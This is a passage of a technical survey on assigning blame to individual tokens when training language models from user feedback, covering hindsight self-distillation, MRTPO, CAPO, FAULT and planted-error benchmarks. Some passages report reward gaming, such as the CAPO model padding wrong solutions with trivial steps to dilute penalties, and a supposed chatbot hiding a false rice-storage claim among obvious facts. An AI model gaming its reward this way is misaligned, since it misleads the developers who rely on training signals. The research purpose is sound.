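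If the user gave the negative rating because the answer was too long, deleting any sentence might have pleased them, but the reward model lowers its score unless the deleted sentence is the false claim. If the user wanted a warning about rice left out overnight, deletion can't reveal the problem because the answer contains no such warning. A developer could insert one and score the result, but would first have to guess that it was missing. If the user was annoyed by a slow connection, the tests will usually still single out a sentence, because one nearly always has the lowest credit.

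Reber and colleagues say that RATE explains a reward model in isolation, and that it isn't clear how the model's preferences will affect a chatbot trained on its scores.

A developer could measure real reactions by showing different versions to other users at random. This would satisfy both of Zhang's conditions for a causal conclusion, but it would need a lot of traffic. At the 0.6% rating rate that Nam and colleagues found among Google developers, collecting 100 ratings for the rice answer and each of its five leave-one-out versions would take about 100,000 showings. Testing all 32 subsets would take more than 500,000. Most of the leave-one-out versions would also tell people to keep rice for three weeks, so no responsible developer could run this test on a claim already suspected of being dangerous. The test is more practical for a harmless closing line or a lecturing tone, but it measures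 how users react on average, and the person who clicked thumbs-down may have had a different reason.

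## Does a stated reason show where the fault is?

Suppose the user who disliked the rice answer types "Three weeks? That can't be safe" instead of clicking thumbs-down. This reply rules out most of the explanations that a bare rating leaves open, because the user is objecting to the content, not the length or tone. Only one sentence in the answer mentions three weeks, so a person could mark the fault from this reply alone, and a language model often can too.

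Some user replies don't show where the fault is. "That's wrong" could refer to any claim in the answer, "too long" doesn't refer to a particular place, and a user who writes "thanks anyway" may have a complaint they haven't stated. A training system also has to turn the reply into a number for each token. One method, hindsight conditioning, is to show the model the user's later message and measure which tokens of its earlier answer become less likely.

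### Scoring the old answer with the complaint in view

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, run the model over its original answer twice, once with the user's next message in the prompt and once without. The advantage of token $y_i$ is the difference between its two log-probabilities:

$$A_i = \log \pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i}) - \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

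Here $x$ is the conversation up to the answer, $o$ is the user's next message, and $y_{<i}$ is the part of the answer before the token. If "weeks" has a probability of 0.4 without the complaint and 0.05 with it, its advantage is −2.08. A token that is equally likely with and without the complaint has an advantage of zero. The calculation takes little extra compute because the model doesn't have to generate any new text.

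This difference works as an advantage because it comes from a sensible training goal, which is to make the model answer as it would have done if it had known about the complaint. At one position, let $\pi$ be the model's ordinary probabilities and $q$ its probabilities with the complaint in view, which training holds fixed. A standard measure of the gap between them is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{q(a)}$. Its gradient is

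$$\sum_a \nabla\pi(a)\, \log\frac{\pi(a)}{q(a)} + \sum_a \nabla \pi(a) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[A(a)\, \nabla \log \pi(a)\big]$$

The second sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to one. So, on average, closing the gap is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning with $A$ as the advantage. Researchers call this self-distillation because the model learns from its own better-informed predictions.

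In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet." and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only." Given this reply, "YES" is still a good start, but the model should now assign a high probability to the answer ending there. If the comma's probability falls from 0.7 to 0.02, its advantage is −3.56. The next word, "water", may get a much smaller penalty, because it is a natural continuation after the comma even given the complaint. Its probability might fall only from 0.6 to 0.5, for an advantage of −0.18. These numbers are invented, but they show why the penalty tends to be concentrated where an answer first goes wrong.

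The reply goes into the prompt before the answer, with an instruction to use it as a guide. This works for a reply like "Three weeks? That can't be safe", which makes sense without the answer. A reply like "Your third sentence is wrong" is harder to use, because at each position the model has only the words of the answer written so far, and the reply doesn't identify the error in the sentence to come.

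### A complaint can make the fault look more likely

The advantage has the right sign only if the model treats the complaint as advice. A complaint is also evidence about what the answer said, and that evidence pushes the advantage toward the wrong sign.

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, worked out what the advantage measures if the model's two sets of predictions are consistent with each other under the rules of probability. By Bayes' rule, it equals

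$$A_i = \log P(o \mid x, y_{\le i}) - \log P(o \mid x, y_{<i})$$

A token then gets positive credit if it makes the user's message easier to predict. A developer wants this when the message is a correct answer or a passed test, but it can be the opposite of what they want when the message is a complaint. In the earlier example, the false storage claim appeared in 20% of answers and raised the chance of a thumbs-down from 10% to 60%. If the same figures hold for written complaints, 60% of the answers that draw a complaint contain the claim. A model that treated the complaint purely as evidence would raise the claim's probability from 20% to 60%. The claim would then have an advantage of +1.10, and training would encourage it.

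Kleine Buening and colleagues' prompt includes an instruction meant to prevent this, so the method depends on the model following it. They think the method works best when the model can already interpret follow-up messages reliably. They also show that, under assumptions they call idealised, the advantages add up to the user's hidden reward minus a correction term. But one of those assumptions is that the model interprets the message in the Bayesian way, and that interpretation causes the problem here.

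Shen and colleagues also found that, in one programming answer, filler phrases and the word "import" got about as much credit as the choice of algorithm, because they too made the feedback more predictable. Their correction, CREDIT, scores the same answer and feedback with an unrelated question in place of the real one, then subtracts a fraction of that score from the original score. In their example, this removed most of the credit from the filler and gave the wrong choice of algorithm a negative score.

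### Training on real conversations

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on about 14,000 real chatbot conversations from WildFeedback, a dataset filtered for signs of feedback such as dissatisfaction or requests for corrections. These conversations yielded about 50,000 answers that were followed by a user message. They also trained on a random sample of the same size from WildChat, the unfiltered collection from which WildFeedback was drawn.

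| Model and training data | AlpacaEval | Following instructions (IFEval) | Arena-Hard, maths and coding | Arena-Hard, creative writing | Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, filtered chats | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 | 16.2 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, unfiltered chats | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 | 14.0 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, before | 37.9 | 81.9 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 58.1 |
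| Qwen3-4B, filtered chats | 46.1 | 83.2 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 58.0 |

Qwen3-8B improved on every test with the filtered chats. Qwen3-4B improved far more on AlpacaEval but got worse at maths and coding. The unfiltered chats helped Qwen3-8B less and slightly lowered its maths and coding score. That is still a fairly good result, since most user messages contain no complaint.

Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the averaging argument for fresh samples doesn't apply here, because GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote the logged answers. When they trained Qwen3-4B to imitate those answers, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9, so the gains didn't come from copying.

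The evidence that the method assigned blame to the right words is much weaker. It consists of heatmaps of token advantages for a small set of illustrative conversations. In one, a user asks for an email to be rewritten in a formal tone, and "Hey", "Quick" and "Just" get strongly negative advantages. In another, the user follows a request for an email with "What is 27*4?", and the advantages are close to zero throughout. These results are sensible, but nobody counted how often the method found the fault, and the benchmark tests had no comparison that assigned the same total blame to different tokens.

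Unrelated messages sometimes produced weakly positive advantages, especially on tokens where the model's uncertainty had been high. A user who gives up on a bad answer and changes the subject could therefore slightly reinforce that answer.

Complaints about style may be easier to learn from, because the same user tends to repeat them. In a test with a simulated user who liked short, casual and simple summaries, Qwen3-4B beat its original version more than 85% of the time after only 50 interactions. Qwen3-8B both simulated the user and judged the results, so real users might have preferred the new summaries less often.

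### The form of the reason matters

A user might reply to the rice answer by pasting in a correct one from a food-safety website. The pasted answer contains more information than "Three weeks? That can't be safe", but it may show less clearly where the fault is.

*The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) compared two kinds of feedback on mathematical solutions by a model with 1.7 billion parameters. One was a correct reference solution, and the other was a critique by a larger model, which repeated the correct steps and replaced the first wrong one. With the reference solution, nearly every token got a negative advantage, even in a solution that was entirely correct, because the reference used different wording and a different method. With the critique, the correct steps got positive advantages and the negative ones were concentrated just after the error.

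The critique's wording also mattered. When it quoted the wrong step in full and then corrected it, the wrong tokens got positive advantages. Kara and Ersoy suggest this happens because language models tend to copy text already in the prompt. When the critique only stated that the solution was correct, without repeating it, the correct tokens got negative advantages. Users often quote what they object to, as the rice user did with "Three weeks?", so this could be a problem in practice. Kara and Ersoy tested quotations of whole steps, and two quoted words may have a weaker effect.

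Training with the critique gave an average accuracy of 35.8%, compared with 30.6% with the reference solution and 19.7% for GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards. But the test had only 30 problems, and each figure comes from whichever training checkpoint did best on them. The evidence about locating the fault is again a handful of plotted examples.

Good results after training don't show that the blame was assigned to the right part of the response. *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (2026) compared correct and incorrect solutions as the extra information and found that they produced similar trained models. Both changed the model's predictions by about the same amount and mostly in the same direction. On problems with images, the changes from a correct and an incorrect solution had a similarity of 0.72, where 1 means the same direction, compared with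 only 0.77 for two different correct solutions. The gap widened a little near the end of the answer, where the incorrect solution's errors were. Much of what a model learns this way may therefore have little to do with the particular fault.

*AVSD* (2026) gives an example of the same weakness within a single wrong answer. In it, models given only one kind of extra information assigned inconsistent or misleading signs to the most heavily weighted tokens.

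### When the message is only a thumbs-down

If a user clicks dislike without giving a reason, a developer could still describe the click to the model in words, such as "The user disliked this answer." The formula still gives every token an advantage, but the message contains nothing about rice, storage times or length. Any differences between tokens come from what the model has already learned about what people dislike. As with T-REG's contrasting instructions, this can't reveal an error that the model has learned as fact. Training may instead lower the probability of a harmless phrase.

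Models can learn to make better use of a verdict given without a reason, at least in mathematics and programming. In *Self-Distillation Zero*, He, Kaur and colleagues (2026) had a model revise its own wrong solutions after telling it that they were incorrect. They trained the model on the revisions that reached the right answer. The trained reviser was then given each new solution in full, along with the verdict, and scored it token by token.

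In wrong solutions, most of the change in the reviser's predictions was concentrated in a small fraction of the tokens, while in correct ones it was spread much more evenly. In one example, the tokens it marked down were part of a faulty symmetry argument. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average accuracy on eight tests rose from 49.8% to 60.3%, compared with 53.1% for GRPO on the same questions.

The method needs the preparatory training. Before that training, revising an answer raised the model's accuracy on contest problems by only 1.1%, and skipping it left the full method with marginal gains. The method also needs a program that can check which revisions are correct. No such program exists for most chatbot answers, and He, Kaur and colleagues leave that case as an open problem.

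A written explanation seems much more useful than the verdict. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) trained AI agents using a written diagnosis of each attempt, the final score and the immediate result of each action. Performance fell by 1.0 point with the diagnosis alone and by 4.5 points with the immediate results alone.

### A separate location for each reward

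Hindsight conditioning uses the extra information to decide both where credit goes and whether it is positive or negative. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two decisions. Its method for training with several automatic checks at once, MRTPO, takes the sign of the credit from the result of each check.

One of the tasks is text-to-SQL, in which a model turns a question into a database query. Three checks test whether the response has the required format, whether the query runs, and whether it returns the right result. MRTPO uses a text for each check: the format rules, the database's error message and a correct query. The model processes its own response with all three texts in the prompt, then again with one removed. If removing the error message changes the predictions at a token a lot, that token is probably relevant to whether the query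 runs.

For check $k$ and token $t$, MRTPO measures this change as a distance $q_{k,t}$ between the two sets of next-token probabilities, from 0 for no change to 1 for no overlap. It then multiplies the check's advantage by

$$w_{k,t} = (1-\beta) + \beta\, \frac{q_{k,t}}{\bar q_k}$$

where $\bar q_k$ is the average distance over the response and $\beta$ is 0.5. The weights average one, so the total credit stays the same. A token with five times the average distance gets a weight of 3, and a token with no change gets 0.5.

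In one response, the query used a nonexistent table called "telefone" instead of "phone". Removing the error message changed the model's predictions most at that name, so the name received much of the penalty for a query that didn't run. The formatting tags received most of the credit for the correct format.

The table shows how often the trained models' queries returned the right result, averaged over six sets of test questions.

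| Training | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9% | 69.3% |
| GRPO on the combined reward | 65.4% | 70.9% |
| Separate rewards, each spread evenly | 67.3% | 71.6% |
| Self-distillation from a reference solution | 59.0% | 71.5% |
| MRTPO | 68.6% | 73.2% |

The gain over spreading each reward evenly is small for both models, and for the smaller model it is within the variation between training runs. But a good control supports the larger model's result. When Zhai and colleagues shuffled the weights among the tokens of each response, accuracy fell to 71.0%, so the gain depended on which tokens got the credit. Accuracy was 72.6% when all three checks used the same weights. MRTPO made each training step take 10% to 20% longer.

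On another task, in which instructions had several requirements, Zhai and colleagues could compare the weights with the part of the response that each check examined. For requirements the response had met, that part made up about a tenth of the tokens and had about 30% of the total distance. For requirements it had failed, that part had 9.5% of the tokens and 17.7% of the distance in one model. With $\beta$ at 0.5, its share of the penalty would rise only from 9.5% to 13.6%. But some of the remaining distance was in a sensible place. If the response lacked required quotation marks, the distance moved to the opening token, where the first mark should have been, so a written requirement can make it possible to locate an omission.

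An ordinary rating has no text for MRTPO to remove. A developer can write down what a format check examines, but only the user knows what prompted a thumbs-down. Zhai and colleagues also note that the method can't assign a reward for something like length to particular parts of a response, even when the developer knows that length is the criterion. A typed complaint might provide the missing text. The complaint would then locate the fault, while the rating would set the sign of the reward, so the fault wouldn't be rewarded because the complaint made it look more likely. However, Zhai and colleagues tested only automatic checks.

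### Asking another model for the reason

If the user gives no reason, a developer can ask a second language model to find one. In *CAPO*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2025) gave mathematical solutions to a critic model with 70 or 72 billion parameters, which listed the wrong steps in each. People can also mark the faulty passages, but the critic can label every new solution during training.

Each token gets a reward of

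$$R_t = 2\,r - \mathbb{1}(t \text{ is in a wrong step})$$

where $r$ is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Tokens in a correct solution therefore get 2, or 1 if their step is wrong. Tokens in an incorrect solution get 0 or −1. CAPO then subtracts the average over all tokens in the group of solutions and divides by the standard deviation, much as GRPO does.

This protects the sound parts of a bad answer less than it seems to. If each of the eight rice answers from earlier, six good and two bad, has 200 tokens and each bad one has a 20-token error, the average token reward is 1.475. After the adjustment, each token in a bad answer's false sentence gets −2.69 and each of the other 180 gets −1.60, compared with −1.73 for every token under uniform credit. The false sentence's share of the penalty rises from 10% to about 16%. The sound sentences still get most of the penalty because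 $r$ applies to the whole answer.

CAPO's critic sometimes marks the wrong steps, so Xie, Shi and colleagues usually asked it for four critiques of each solution and combined them by a vote. When a step counted as wrong if at least half of the critiques marked it, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on four mathematics tests was 34.8%, compared with 31.2% under GRPO. With Llama-3-3B, the same rule gave 23.7%, compared with 21.6% under GRPO, but a single critique gave 20.6%.

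The size of the penalty for wrong steps also matters. When Xie, Shi and colleagues raised it from 1 to 5 on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the average reward per token rose during training while the accuracy of the final answers fell. The model had learned to write long solutions full of easy, correct steps. It scored 16.6% on one set of contest problems, compared with 23.9% when trained with the smaller penalty.

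This behaviour is unsurprising because the penalty is averaged over all the tokens in a solution. If 20 tokens in a 200-token wrong solution each get −5, the average is −0.5 per token. Adding 200 tokens of trivial but correct working halves that to −0.25 without fixing the error. A chatbot could dilute the penalty for a false storage time in the same way, by surrounding it with obvious facts about rice. Xie, Shi and colleagues keep the penalty below the reward for a correct final answer, so that a correct solution always earns more than an incorrect one. This method needs a final answer, which a conversation about rice doesn't have.

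Their critic also had the correct answer to each problem, though leaving it out barely changed the results. The instruction to judge each step independently of earlier steps may matter more for ordinary answers. It stops one mistake from making every later step count as wrong, but it would also make the critic miss a contradiction between two storage limits that are each defensible alone.

A critic, like a detector trained on annotators' marks, may find a different fault from the one the user disliked. A developer can show the critic any reply the user left, but the critic then has to interpret it.

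### Thanks for a failed answer

People are often polite about failure, and *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied what happens when a training system mistakes that politeness for approval. A shopping assistant with 0.6 billion parameters served simulated users by day and trained each night on the attempts that seemed to have pleased them. A second small model selected these attempts based on the users' reactions.

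In one attempt, a user asked for men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and the assistant bought nothing. The user replied, "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The reader gave this the top score, with 92% confidence, and the assistant trained to imitate the failed attempt.

In three of the five runs with this reader, test scores fell after the first night from about 13 out of 100 to between 0 and 3, and never recovered. Each of these runs had learned from one to three such polite give-ups, and there were so few examples on the first night that a single misread reply could make up most of the training. The assistants in these runs mostly stopped buying anything, and because every later attempt failed, the reader had only failures to choose from. The other two runs reached 55 and 57, close to the average of 62 for runs that trained on the true outcomes.

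Kongsilp then built a reader that first checks whether the user has given a clear verdict. On recorded reactions, it misread 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as success, down from 15.8%. Four of five new runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, and the fifth collapsed after learning from one give-up. But the stricter reader accepted only about two attempts a day, and by day 60 the other four runs had fallen to between 9 and 22. Almost all of their examples were real successes, and Kongsilp doesn't know why the runs declined.

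The small models may have been unusually easy to damage, and the users were simulated. Kongsilp also wrote the stricter reader's instructions after seeing the earlier failures, and included an example almost identical to the loafers reply. A larger model wouldn't necessarily interpret users' replies better. The 32-billion-parameter model that labelled the training data labelled about half of the politely unhappy and sarcastic replies as approval, even though it had written them.

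Even a perfect reader can't learn from a user's feedback what the user doesn't know. Kongsilp also tested the stricter reader on customer-service tasks in which the simulated customer couldn't see whether the agent had changed the booking or order correctly. The reader correctly understood the customers' sincere thanks, but 80% of the attempts it accepted had failed.

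## How can one check that blame was placed correctly?

Researchers mostly judge these methods by the quality of the trained model. A better model is weak evidence that the blame fell on the faulty words, because giving tokens different weights also changes other aspects of training.

### Other reasons a model might improve

One of these is the size of the update. Suppose a method multiplies the advantage by 4 at 20 tokens and by two-thirds at the other 180, which keeps the average weight at one. If the model was unsure at those 20 tokens and nearly certain elsewhere, the gradients at the 20 might be ten times as long as the others. If the gradients also point in unrelated directions, the whole update is nearly four times as long as it would be with equal weights. Larger updates can help by themselves. When Singh and colleagues doubled GRPO's learning rate on a model with 0.6 billion parameters,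 accuracy rose by 1.9 percentage points, which matched the gain from a method for choosing better training questions.

Answers can also change in length. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, one Llama model's answers late in training averaged 498 tokens with DATC and 605 with GRPO. A judge who prefers short or long answers would then favour one method for a reason unrelated to where that method placed blame.

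Even meaningless additions to training can help. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), an extra training task meant to teach an AI agent about its environment improved the agent's score, but the task's content did not contribute to the gain. The agent scored 69.3% with the correct texts, 76.0% with those texts shuffled, and 73.4% with random words unrelated to the environment. Doubling the ordinary training without any extra task gave only 48.9%.

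Conversely, well-placed credit can produce a worse model. Singh and colleagues tested their step rewards for mathematics by comparing the resulting update with a separate estimate of the direction that would most improve accuracy. They first removed from both the part that weighting whole solutions could achieve. The remaining parts had a similarity of 0.84, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. When they shuffled the rewards within each solution, the similarity fell to −0.01. A log-ratio reward, like the one in DPO, also scored −0.01.

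Yet when Singh and colleagues gave the well-aligned rewards a large weight in training, the model finished 12.4 points below one trained with uniform credit. The similarity stayed above 0.96 at every checkpoint while accuracy fell from 25% to 12%. They think the model may have over-optimised the reward, since it drifted about 30 times as far from its starting point as models trained with a small weight.

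### Controls that change only the position

The most useful control is to shuffle the weights within each response, as in the tests of DATC and MRTPO. If a method's gain disappears after shuffling, the gain must have come from where the weights were placed.

A method can also help by giving some responses more weight than others. If $g_{it}$ is the gradient for token $t$ of response $i$, $w_{it}$ is its weight, $\bar w_i$ is the response's average weight and $A_i$ is its advantage, then the response's contribution to the update splits into two parts:

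$$A_i \sum_t w_{it}\, g_{it} = A_i\, \bar w_i \sum_t g_{it} \;+\; A_i \sum_t (w_{it} - \bar w_i)\, g_{it}$$

The first part treats all tokens in the response alike. Only the second depends on which tokens get the credit.

In *From Visual Affinity to Learning Credit in Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested both parts on questions about images. Their method gives a token more weight if the model's internal state at that token resembles the states typical of responses with the same outcome. The table shows an 8-billion-parameter model's average scores on four sets of questions.

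| Token weights | Average score |
|---|---|
| Uniform | 60.42 |
| Full method | 62.72 |
| Each response's average weight at all its tokens | 61.16 |
| Full method's weights, shuffled within each response | 59.85 |

The full method gained 2.30 points over uniform credit. Weighting whole responses accounts for 0.74 points, and the placement of weights within responses accounts for the other 1.56. The shuffled version did worse than uniform credit, so uneven weights in the wrong places seem to do harm. Comparing the full method only with the shuffled version would therefore overstate the benefit, at 2.87 points. The main scores average repeated tests of the same trained models, not repeated training runs, so a difference of about a point may not be reliable.

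Random weights with the same average and spread are a slightly looser control, because they may not include the few extreme weights in the original. To control for update size, a developer can make the weights in each response add up to a fixed total, as *ARCA* (2026) does. That fixes the amount of credit, but the update can still be much larger than with uniform weights, as in the example with 20 uncertain tokens. A stricter control rescales the weighted update to the size of the uniform one. Even then, common optimisers adjust each parameter's step according to its recent gradients, so it is safer to measure how far the parameters moved and to tune the learning rate separately for each method.

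All these controls still measure the final model, so a method can pass them by blaming words to which the user had no objection.

### Planting an error

A more direct check uses a fault whose location the developer already knows. In a planted-error test, the developer takes a correct answer about storing rice, changes the storage time from three days to three weeks, and runs the method on both versions. Blame should rise at the changed words and stay about the same elsewhere. Testing only the edited version isn't enough, because some methods may put blame on numbers or full stops in every answer.

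A second edit makes the test stricter. Changing "three days" to "72 hours" alters the wording but not the meaning, so blame should barely change. If it rises as much as it did for "three weeks", the method is reacting to unusual wording.

The test can also show why a method failed. If a reward model gives both versions the same score, the developer needs a better reward model. If the score falls but the blame is assigned to the reheating advice, the reward model detected a difference, and the fault is in how the blame was divided among the parts of the response.

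*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) uses planted errors in medical reasoning. Its test set has 225 unmodified chains of reasoning and 225 corrupted versions, with the position of the inserted error as the correct answer. The paper scores methods with the F1 score from ProcessBench, which also penalizes false alarms. A method that locates 80% of the planted errors but also reports errors in 60% of the sound chains gets an F1 score of 53%. Sound examples are just as important when testing methods on user ratings, since some thumbs-downs have causes outside the response.

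Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. A model that wrote "three weeks" itself probably assigned the phrase a relatively high probability, while an inserted error can stand out from the surrounding text. An inserted error can also contradict text that was left unchanged, such as a later instruction to throw the rice away after three days.

### Measuring the result

Three measures are useful once the location of the fault is known. The hit rate is the share of answers in which the most heavily blamed token lies inside the fault. Span overlap compares the set $M$ of tokens that the method marks with the set $F$ of faulty tokens. The share of blame is the fraction of all the blame that falls on the fault. If $A_t$ is a token's advantage, its blame is $b_t = \max(-A_t, 0)$, and

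$$\text{overlap F1} = \frac{2\,|M \cap F|}{|M| + |F|}, \qquad \text{share} = \frac{\sum_{t \in F} b_t}{\sum_t b_t}$$

The false sentence in the rice answer takes up 20 of the answer's 200 tokens. Suppose a method gives 7.5 units of blame to each of ten tokens in that sentence, 2 units to each of 20 tokens in the next sentence, and 0.5 units to each of the remaining 170. The total is 200 units, so the average is one unit per token. A token counts as marked if it gets at least the average.

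| Measure | Uniform credit | The invented method |
|---|---|---|
| Most blamed token is in the false sentence | 10% of the time, by chance | Yes |
| Tokens marked | 200 | 30 |
| Overlap F1 | 18% | 40% |
| Share of blame on the false sentence | 10% | 40% |
| Share relative to uniform credit | 1 | 4 |

The method has a perfect hit rate, yet it places 60% of the blame on sound sentences. The hit rate may matter most to a developer who wants to show a reviewer where to look, but the share of blame matters more for training, because every penalised token affects the update.

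Length can distort these measures. Under uniform credit, each 45-token sound sentence gets 22.5% of the blame and the false sentence gets 10%, so ranking sentences by total blame would put the false one last. Dividing each sentence's blame by its number of tokens fixes this.

The results also depend on where the fault begins and ends, which annotators often disagree about. If the fault is only the two tokens in "three weeks" rather than the whole sentence, and both are among the ten most heavily blamed, the method's overlap falls from 40% to 12.5% and its share of blame from 40% to 7.5%. But that share rises from 4 to 7.5 times what uniform credit would give. Because the choice of boundary can make the same blame look better on one measure and worse on another, a developer should report results for both the phrase and the sentence.

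### Swapping one concept

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* contains a small test of a similar kind, which uses a conflict with the user's profile instead of a false statement. The researchers gave a model a short profile of a user, such as "morning", and an empty profile for comparison. They then scored two versions of a text about getting food, one with "spaghetti" and one with "pancakes". For each token $a_j$ after text $s$, they calculated how much the profile changed its log-probability, and then how much that change differed between the two versions:

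$$\Delta L(a_j) = \log \pi_{\text{profile}}(a_j \mid s) - \log \pi_{\text{empty}}(a_j \mid s), \qquad D_j = \big|\Delta L_{1}(a_j) - \Delta L_{2}(a_j)\big|$$

If the morning profile lowers the probability of "spaghetti" from 0.10 to 0.02 and raises that of "pancakes" from 0.05 to 0.30, their log probabilities change by −1.61 and +1.79, so $D_j$ is 3.40. The researchers converted each $D_j$ into a Z-score, the number of standard deviations it is above the text's average.

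| Profile | Words swapped | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian | chicken / tofu | 2.69 | 3.69 |
| Lives in a cold climate | beach / mountains | 1.78 | 1.01 |
| Lives in a cold climate | surf / ski | 3.31 | 2.86 |
| Morning | spaghetti / pancakes | 4.26 | 3.13 |
| Favours stricter gun control | less / more | 2.09 | 1.77 |

The paper concludes that a prompt can produce token scores that change at the relevant words. This is encouraging for hindsight conditioning, which puts the user's complaint in the prompt and makes a similar comparison.

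However, this evidence is weak because the test used only four pairs of short texts. The design also favours a peak at the swapped words, because the formula compares two different words there and the same word after nearly the same text everywhere else. Taking the absolute value removes the direction of the difference, so the score would be just as high if the morning profile had favoured spaghetti. Keeping the sign and adding a swap that is irrelevant to the profile would make the test much more informative.

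### An agent that diagnoses its own failures

In *My FAULT* (October 2026), Zhu, Liu and colleagues report the most detailed recent check of where blame falls. They trained AI agents on tasks including ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent has up to 30 steps to complete a household chore. Their method, FAULT, separates finding an error from deciding how much it matters.

After each attempt, the model reads the record and the outcome, then lists its own errors. Every entry needs a type from a fixed table, a step number and an exact quotation from that step. A program discards entries whose quotation doesn't match the step. FAULT then estimates a penalty for each type of error by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task. Types associated with failure get a positive penalty, and the others get zero.

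If $x_k$ is the number of errors of type $k$ per step and $w_k$ is the price, the attempt's total penalty $P$ and the share $\delta_t$ for step $t$ are

$$P = \lambda\, \text{clip}\Big(\sum_k w_k x_k,\, 0,\, 1\Big), \qquad \delta_t = P\, \frac{h_t}{\sum_r h_r}$$

where $h_t$ adds up the prices of the errors at that step, the clip function keeps the sum between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A cap keeps the penalty smaller than the difference in reward between success and failure. The model gets no reinforcement for the text of its diagnoses, which removes a direct incentive to report fewer errors.

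In one failed attempt to find and clean some lettuce, the agent searched five places and then went back to the fridge it had already checked. FAULT put 82% of the penalty on that step. A separate language model that saw only the actions and the game's replies picked the same step as decisive. Zhu and colleagues chose this example from among the successful matches, so it illustrates how the method works but doesn't show how often it succeeds.

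They also measured blame on wasted steps, where the agent gave a valid command and the game replied "Nothing happens." In failed attempts, FAULT placed 3.67 times as much blame on these steps as an even spread would, while GRPO placed 0.48 times as much. A program can identify these steps from the game's reply, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's judgement.

It is fairer to compare 3.67 with 1, the score strictly uniform credit would get, than with GRPO's 0.48, and the difference is still large. GRPO scored below 1 because the training setup also had a small penalty for invalid commands. When all eight attempts at a task fail, GRPO's ordinary advantages are zero, so all the remaining blame falls on the invalid commands and none on the wasted steps.

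Finding the decisive mistake was harder. For each of 300 failed attempts, the separate model marked the earliest step whose correction would most likely have saved the attempt. FAULT penalised that step most heavily in 82 of them (27%). Zhu and colleagues also calculated the mean reciprocal rank, in which an attempt scores 1 if the marked step has the highest penalty, a half if it has the second highest, and so on. With an error of one step allowed, FAULT scored 0.494 and random ranking scored 0.266. GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that compares steps taken in similar situations, scored 0.303 on its own failed attempts.

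These labels are another model's judgments, and nobody corrected the marked steps to see whether the attempts would then succeed. When the model labelled 48 attempts a second time, its choice was within one step of the first in 75% of cases. At the start of training, the diagnoser placed the main error within two steps of the reference in only 48% of held-out cases, below the 60% standard set by Zhu and colleagues. Checking that a quotation exists does not show that the quoted text contains a mistake.

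The trained agent completed 91.0% of new household tasks, compared with 71.6% for GRPO from the same starting model. On shorter question-answering tasks, it scored slightly lower than GRPO, 43.8% against 45.7%. Each result comes from one training run, and no experiment moved the same penalties to random steps. The closest variant spread the penalty over every step and completed 77.6% of the household tasks, but it differed in other ways too. The blame measurements are therefore better evidence about FAULT's placement than the success rates are.

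### Benchmarks with known faults

Several benchmarks measure how well a language model finds a fault when asked directly. A good result has to beat guessing by position, because errors may cluster in predictable places. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) made this comparison on ProcessBench's mathematical solutions. *CatchBench* (2026) made a similar comparison on failed runs by AI agents, using the procedure from the Who&When benchmark.

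| Benchmark | Error finder | Exact step found | Best simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench, school problems | Qwen2.5-7B | 52% | 19% |
| ProcessBench, competition problems (MATH) | Qwen2.5-7B | 38% | 19% |
| ProcessBench, olympiad problems (Omni-MATH) | Qwen2.5-7B | 33% | 23% |
| CatchBench | GPT-5.5 | 45% | 21% |
| CatchBench | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 | 45–50% | 21% |

The ProcessBench figures cover only flawed solutions and come from a small model, so they are weak evidence of what the best current models can do. A model with 24 billion parameters did no better, at 32% to 49%. The CatchBench figures are better evidence because GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 are recent, powerful models and still missed the decisive step in about half the runs.

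Who&When has 184 annotated failures by teams of AI agents. In *DeFA* (2026), a model that checked each record step by step found the exact step in 22% to 27% of cases across three set-ups, and came within three steps in about 60%. Allowing an error of three steps can make a method look much better than it is. In a 20-step record, always guessing a step near the middle would come within three steps of 35% of the possible positions.

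Naming the right agent is also easier than finding the right step. GPT-4o named the responsible agent in 59.8% of the benchmark's hand-crafted cases but the exact step in only 6.9%, according to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026). A similar critic might correctly say that the rice answer has a food-safety problem but mark the wrong sentence.

None of these tasks is much like an ordinary chatbot answer. A program can check the result of a mathematical solution, and an agent's actions have visible consequences, but the rice answer can't be checked in either way. PRMBench, which *GPRM* (2026) describes, is a little closer because its task is to find every wrong step, not only the first, though it still tests reasoning. The nearest match is probably RAGTruth, where annotators marked unsupported statements in ordinary answers and summaries.

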